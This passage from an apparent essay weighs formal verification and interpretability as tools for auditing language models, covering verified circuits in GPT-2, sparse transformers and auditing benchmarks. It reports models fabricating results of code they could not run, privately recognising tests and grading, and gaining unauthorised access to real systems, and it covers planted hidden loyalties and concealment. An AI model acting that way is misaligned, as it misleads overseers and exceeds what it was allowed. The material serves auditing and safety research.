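If proofs about extracted programs don't cover the network, one option is to run the programs instead of the network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems should generally run as ordinary code with a proof that it meets its specification. Developers would use neural networks to help discover the algorithms but would not deploy the networks. The paper also calls for secure hardware that blocks code without such a proof from running.

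Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. For many tasks, such as translation, neural networks already discover algorithms better than people do. Language models could write the code, or interpretability tools could convert a trained network into code, as Michaud and colleagues later did on a small scale. AI could then find the proofs. People would not have to trust that AI, because they could check its proofs, which is much easier than finding them. A complete checker for one widely used proof system takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make sure it is complete.

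They don't expect the code to perform worse than the network. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and a trained network is just one way of running a computation in parallel. This is plausible for binary addition, where the extracted program is perfect. For tasks without a short algorithm, code that matches the network's performance might be nearly as hard to verify.

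They also argue that a proof is the only real assurance of safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or check. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and there may be no practical way to tell whether a proof exists.

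AI systems now write code and machine-checked proofs much better than they did in 2023, so generating both looks less daunting. The main objection concerns the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs work on fully specified rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, deriving strong guarantees about an AI system acting in the world would require very accurate data about the state of the world. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a system that produces only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Specifying this would require a mathematical definition of what a molecule must not do to a human body.

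In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly criticizes proposals that depend on biology, saying that they require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety, partly because verified tools would not be competitive with generally capable AI.

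Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this objection by recommending that people start with problems that are easy to specify. For example, the requirement that nobody gain access to a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state, and a proof that a system meets it would be valuable. The objection is much stronger for tasks such as ranking search results. A search company could already run BM25 and prove many things about it, but the results would probably be worse, and relevance has no exact definition that a better program could be proved to meet.

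### Building a verified program into GPT-2

Somani's main experiment replaces part of a neural network with a program. The task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani first verified circuits for this task and a similar one with brackets in a model with about 8,000 parameters, then tried a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads.

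That model had to be changed before a solver could handle it. Somani trained it with a form of attention that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, and with an activation function made of two straight lines. The model also had 25 steps that rescale its internal vectors using square roots and division, and further training made it possible to remove all of them. These changes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from about 23.0 to 24.7.

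Somani then looked for existing circuits and tested each on prompts not used in the search. One task uses quotation marks, and the other uses square and curly brackets. Both require finding the opening mark and copying its type.

| Prompts used in the search | New prompts | Quotation circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

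The last bracket circuit got every prompt right only because it included all 144 heads, so it hardly narrows down where the model does the task. The last quotation circuit had 17 connections and made one mistake. Since the tasks are so similar, the difference probably comes from how this model happened to distribute the computation. An auditor who recognised the same algorithm in both cases, "find the opening mark and copy its type", would have learned little about how much of the network a proof had to cover.

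Somani then built a circuit instead of trying to verify one that training had produced. The domain was now the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half for each type of quotation mark, and Somani made no claim about other prompts. Somani replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs. Each program selects the positions the head reads from, using only the tokens and their positions, while learned matrices still determine what the head copies.

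The modified model then needed some retraining to restore its performance, and this repeatedly made it stop relying on the programs. Training rewards right answers however the model gets them, so if another part of the model can provide the answer, training can strengthen that part and make the program unnecessary. This happened even in the model with 8,000 parameters. When Somani added a penalty to make that model depend on the programs, another head took over the computation. A more elaborate penalty solved the problem there, but not in the larger model, whose choices still didn't change when both programs were removed.

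To find out where the alternative route came from, Somani tested the model from before the programs were inserted. With the two heads switched off, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. So the route already existed, and training only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

To solve this, Somani froze every weight outside the two program heads and trained only the matrices inside them. Those matrices have no effect when the heads are off, so the model then behaves exactly as it did before this training, and the training can't have created a new detour. The trained model got all 1,280 prompts right, but its perplexity rose to 25.6, about 11 per cent above the ordinary model's. One of the two program heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the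 output.

A verifier using exact fractions proved four things about this circuit:

- It chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect its choice.
- Removing any of the three connections gives the wrong answer on 640 prompts.
- Small changes to the circuit's final internal vector never alter its choice.

Only the last of these covers a continuous range. The score of each quotation mark t is a linear function of the final vector r, u_t · r + b_t. If every number in r can change by up to ε, the lead of the right mark y over the wrong mark t can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the corresponding entries of u_y and u_t. For example, if the lead were 3 and the sum were 200, the right mark would stay ahead as long as every number in r changed by less than 3/200 = 0.015. The smallest such limit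 across the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

The whole check took 67 seconds. An earlier version that encoded the circuit in full took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so setting up 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week. The new version is faster because the program fixes where the head attends on each prompt, which leaves only arithmetic.

The proof covers only the three-connection circuit, with the rest of the model's contributions set to zero, so it doesn't verify GPT-2 as a whole. Somani says it doesn't show that the original model's attention works like the program. It also compares only the two quotation marks, so it doesn't show that the model would choose either of them over every other token. The full rebuilt model got all 1,280 prompts right, but Somani established this by running the model, not by proof. That model still contains the backup route, so on most of the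 prompts its answer doesn't depend on the program. The circuit also fails on an input that a solver found outside the domain.

Somani acknowledges that, for the first property, running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been nearly as good. The method of freezing the rest of the network is more useful, because it lets an auditor check whether retraining could have bypassed an installed program. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) is broader but less strict. According to Somani, it replaces a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2-style models with Python programs, moderately increasing perplexity, but it accepts programs that only approximate the original attention patterns.

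### Networks that are readable from the start

Somani's circuit resembles one that researchers at OpenAI had found in a network designed to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less able to spread a calculation over many parts.

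Each of the 20 test tasks was a simple choice between two ways to continue some code. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

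Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It uses an average, although it appears to count how deeply the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than a single bracket in 10 tokens (0.1). Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

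This is one of the clearest cases in which understanding an algorithm helped someone predict what a network would do on new inputs, but the prediction required knowing the exact algorithm. Someone who had labelled the circuit "counts brackets" and proved that counting works for lists of any length would have wrongly predicted that the network would too.

Gao and colleagues support their circuits with ablations instead of proofs, and acknowledge that ablations are an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their models should be easier to verify than ordinary ones, because fewer connections mean fewer terms to bound, but they did not try to verify them. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

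The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and they struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned mappings between the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model had the expected effect on the ordinary one, but they call these results preliminary.

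A network can also be built without training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (November 2026) had an AI agent write a transformer's weights directly in code. The agent could test and revise each version, but could not use any form of training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 exact tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, produced networks that were right on all 2,000 hidden test examples. The smallest networks with perfect scores on the visible examples had a median of 166 parameters. A new session of the same AI could rebuild a working network from a description of at most 200 words.

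The agent mostly wrote known algorithms into the weights, which makes proofs much easier. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, it used a version of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of A and B. Each replacement keeps the greatest common divisor the same, because any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference. Starting with 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

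The network repeats this step 1,000 times, and a short argument shows that this is enough for any two positive numbers up to 999. After the first step, the two numbers add up to the larger of the original pair, which is at most 999. Each later step lowers the sum by at least 1 until one of the numbers is zero. A zero must therefore appear by step 999, and one more step puts the answer in first place. The numbers 999 and 1 need all 1,000 steps. With 5,000 and 1, the network would get only as far as 4,000 and 1. A full proof, which Mehta and colleagues did not attempt, would also have to cover rounding errors and the parts of the network that read the digits and write the answer.

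Direct programming did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but it did worse on language, where the agent had no complete algorithm to copy. The agent's best network for judging whether a text is positive or negative relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule that flips positive words after a negation. On three of the four language tasks, the networks did clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but they did worse on the fourth, recognising paraphrases.

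## What does this mean for auditing large language models?

People who audit a large language model mostly want to know whether it has aims that its developers didn't intend, whether it deceives people, and whether it behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers can look inside a network for the textbook formulas for ranking and addition, but hidden aims have no such formula. An auditor therefore wouldn't know which computation to look for and would have no existing theorems to apply to it.

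These properties also lack exact specifications. Suppose an auditor wanted to prove that a model never deceives anyone. Requiring that it never state a falsehood would be too strict, because stories contain falsehoods and an honest mistake isn't a lie. It would also be too weak, because a model can mislead by leaving out a fact. A better definition is that the model never tries to make someone believe what it internally represents as false. The property ψ then refers to the model's beliefs and intentions, so the auditor would first need a proven method for reading those from its internal values.

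In practice, evaluators measure something simpler, such as how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this using a test called MASK. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models because it was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions steered it that way. Its reasoning identified the moon landing claim as false but rated the response as low in harm. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is dishonesty or harmless obedience, and no proof could settle the question.

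Behaving differently under test is easier to specify, at least in part. An auditor could require a model to take the same action on two inputs that are identical except that one contains a sign that it is a test, much as a ranker should give the same score to the male and female versions of a document. But nobody can list every sign a model might detect, so a proof would cover only the ones the auditor thought of.

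Developers therefore rely on written arguments for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic misalignment through eight claims. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. Several of the other claims depend on this one, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden evidence of misbehaviour. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

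### What interpretability has added to audits

Anthropic has used interpretability in several of its audits. For Mythos 5.1, it used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal values at one token into a written description. An AI investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

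In one coding session, the model wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second won decisively in its test runs, although it had no tool for running code. The interpretability descriptions at the tokens reporting this result indicated that the model was making it up, which suggests deliberate fabrication rather than confusion. But anyone could have caught the false report without interpretability by noticing that the tool was missing.

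Another case would have been harder to detect from behaviour. In a simulated conversation covering many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model. The model responded well and kept pointing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. In its visible reasoning, the model considered this kind of possibility only briefly, and much later.

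In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had decided to take a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to do so. If so, the written reasoning was a poor guide to the decision, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was to how it added.

Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. However, it ran the method on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The method could therefore help to explain suspicious behaviour, but it was unlikely to find a problem that did not show in the model's behaviour. All the internal values came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The descriptions are themselves the output of a neural network, with no proven limit on how often they are wrong.

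Interpretability has probably contributed most to finding out whether models recognise tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Overview*, a digest of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

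Digital Applied (2026) summarises a similar finding from the June card for Mythos 5. In coding environments where the model had good opportunities to game the grading, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed a hidden awareness of being graded. The model almost never put this awareness into words, and it affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. Behavioural tests would probably have missed it, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test.

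The most serious recent problems came to light through the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

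Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This is not surprising for such a rare event. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, so an audit with 10,000 runs of the same kind would have had about an 81 per cent chance of finding none. Tools that read internal values would have had the same problem, because they only work on inputs that someone runs. Anthropic has since added a test in which the model is given a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

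The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its white-box findings had no comparable effect.

Outside reviewers have had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator, using only the risk report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms. A reviewer who has only the developer's report can judge whether the argument makes sense, but can't check any claim about the model's internals.

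### Audits where someone knows the answer

In a real audit, auditors don't know in advance what there is to find, so researchers also plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors can discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it had been trained to do.

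Three teams found the aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams had access to both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from their success how much interpretability contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared individual tools on 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models in two ways not to confess it.

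An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times, using ordinary chat and, in most set-ups, one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
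| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's reply for it. None of the three best tools requires access to the model's internals. They helped only when another AI supplied a wide range of prompts, so the variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the tools themselves.

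The five tools that use internal values raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

This is a fair test of how useful the tools are to an agent like this one, but not of how much information they contain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better. The scoring is also generous, because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses, whereas a real auditor would have to investigate them.

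Even a perfect score would be of little use for verification. The agent has to describe the behaviour in words, not find the computation that produces it, so a correct answer provides neither an algorithm nor an exact specification.

### Partial tools or complete explanations

Researchers disagree about how much of a network interpretability should try to explain. Neel Nanda, who led the study that found rotations in the modular addition network, now favours partial tools. In late 2025, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind, disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, argued that researchers should choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and measure whether more elaborate ones do better. On this view, a detector that catches most attempts at deception is worth having even if nobody can explain the rest of the network. AuditBench applies a similar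 standard, which sparse autoencoders did not meet.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) makes the case for complete explanations. Christiano, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worries that the usual methods could all fail together. Training that penalises bad behaviour may produce models that try harder to avoid the penalty, including by hiding what they do. Interpretability might reveal this, but developers might then have no good way to fix it. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

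ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a model performs well in training and use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations. For example, the explanation might show that a model answers truthfully only when it classifies its situation as training. Developers could then train the model on these predictions as well as on its observed behaviour.

This plan requires every regularity in a network's behaviour to have an explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50 per cent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

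Supporters of partial tools can cite those odds. They can also point out that nobody appears to have explained even ARC's 432-parameter network well enough to match sampling. Christiano replies that few projects of this size could reduce the risk as much, and that there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach doesn't work. In the discussion below the post, he also concedes that developers could push existing methods much harder, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. This seems to be the best argument for partial tools, because if the most likely cause of failure is that developers apply existing methods badly, improving those methods may do more good than preparing a replacement.

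Partial tools suit auditors who are looking for faults, because one reliable reading of a model's internal state can be enough to reveal a problem. To show that there is no problem, an auditor needs an account of everything that could affect the output. A tool that explains 90 per cent of a model's behaviour can't rule out a hidden aim in the other 10 per cent. ARC's approach wouldn't provide a guarantee either, because it is designed to produce accurate estimates, but it is meant to account for the whole network.

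### How far complete decomposition has scaled

Parameter decomposition is another attempt at a complete account. It splits each of a network's weight matrices into pieces that add up to the original matrix. Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction, V, and adds that amount times another vector, U, to the matrix's output. The method looks for pieces such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input, and removing any combination of the others leaves the network's output unchanged.

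A verifier would want that last requirement to hold exactly, because it covers the most damaging combination of removals as well as the average one. In practice, training searches for damaging combinations and adjusts the pieces to withstand them, which makes the decomposition more faithful but doesn't prove that no worse combination exists.

According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), the largest language model that anyone had fully decomposed has four blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, and 28 million parameters outside its embeddings. Its decomposition has 9,972 pieces. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 36,000 times as large.

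The pieces also depend partly on chance. When researchers decomposed the same model from two random starting points, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Such differences can have harmless causes, but an auditor couldn't assume that either set of pieces is the only correct description of the network.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the network uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest as an unexplained remainder. They applied this method to the four-block model's handling of CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The decomposition took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 pieces.

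A model containing only these pieces had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on other languages. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.6 means that the reduced model typically gives the original's next token only about 55 per cent of the probability that the original gave it (e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55). This is close enough to show that the pieces account for much of the original's behaviour on CSS, but a guarantee would need a far smaller error and a bound on the worst case.

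The researchers also studied a 12-block model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, but only on two common lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, the model gave each abbreviation for the wrong library, and most of its other predictions barely changed. This is good evidence that they had found where the model stores these facts, because the method was not trained to make such swaps work. But memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers warn that the method may miss some mechanisms when a network has several that do the same task.

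### What a verified addition circuit would establish

If a developer tells an auditor that a model "contains a verified addition circuit", the auditor should first ask which inputs the proof covers. If it covers prompts such as "226 + 68 =" with both numbers from 0 to 999, there are only a million prompts. The developer could establish the same result by running the whole model on all of them, without finding a circuit.

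A circuit would be more useful if it supported a proof about inputs too numerous to test, such as the same sums inside invoices or long conversations. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, like the ranker's, there are about 10⁴⁴⁸ ways to fill 100 tokens before the sum, and a proof about the short prompts doesn't cover any of them.

The auditor also needs a bound on the residual error. If the circuit always scores the right answer at least 3 points above any other, then proving that the rest of the network always changes each answer's score by less than 1.5 points would guarantee that the right answer still scores highest. An average change of 0.2 points in a test doesn't prove that bound.

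Other paths to the output can make a correct proof about a circuit irrelevant. Suppose the circuit adds the items on an invoice correctly, but another part of the model adds 10 to the total whenever the invoice comes from a particular supplier. The model would overcharge people even though every theorem about the circuit was true. Or the model might have a backup route for sums, like the one Somani found for closing quotation marks, so that its answers don't depend on the verified circuit. An auditor could test for a backup route by removing the circuit and checking whether the answers change.

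The proof may also become outdated, because it applies to particular weights and developers often continue to train a model after analysing it. Even if the circuit survives, someone would have to run the proof again on the new weights. This would take little work if a program does the checking and the circuit has kept its form. If training has moved the computation elsewhere, researchers might have to find the circuit again. The auditor should therefore ask for a check of the exact version that people will use.

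Finally, the auditor has to ask whether the property matters for safety. Correct addition matters if people rely on the model to calculate drug doses, but it reveals almost nothing about the model's aims. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden loyalties in Llama by training small adjustments to its weights. This probably left most of its arithmetic intact, so a proof that the model adds correctly might well have succeeded both before and after the training.

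The developer could make a narrower claim that would be easier to use: "This version of the whole model gives the right sum on all one million of these prompts." This claim specifies exactly what was checked, although it doesn't mention a circuit.

### What testing alone would cost

Without a proof, an auditor has to rely on testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million uses, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule. If one test failed, the auditor would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same bound.

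If each test cost $1, 3 million tests would cost $3 million. A person or an automated judge would also have to assess every result. If the judge recognised only half of the failures, the auditor would need twice as many tests. If it raised a false alarm once in a thousand tests, people would have to investigate about 3,000 false alarms.

This is feasible for a large developer, since Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after its security incidents. Some published audits are much smaller. To check whether Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic examined 500 transcripts from one set of tests and 300 from another, and generally saw no signs of it. Assuming the reviewers would have recognised underperformance, the 3/n rule bounds its rate at about 0.6 per cent in the first set and 1 per cent in the second. The main behavioural audit ran about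 4,100 investigations for each model. Even if it had found no failures, that would only bound the failure rate at about one in 1,400 investigations.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass 3 million recognisable tests and still fail often in real use. Interpretability that is far from complete can still help by showing which tests the model seems to have recognised, so that auditors can discount those tests or make them more realistic.

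Knowing how a model works internally might also reduce the number of results that people have to judge. Suppose researchers established that a certain failure can happen only when a particular internal signal is active, and that the signal is active on one input in a thousand. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million, they would only need to show that the rate among those inputs is below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 tests. They might have to run the model on 3 million ordinary inputs to find that many, but they could ignore the rest. This works only if they know that the failure never happens without the signal, and to establish that, they would again have to account for every other path through the network.
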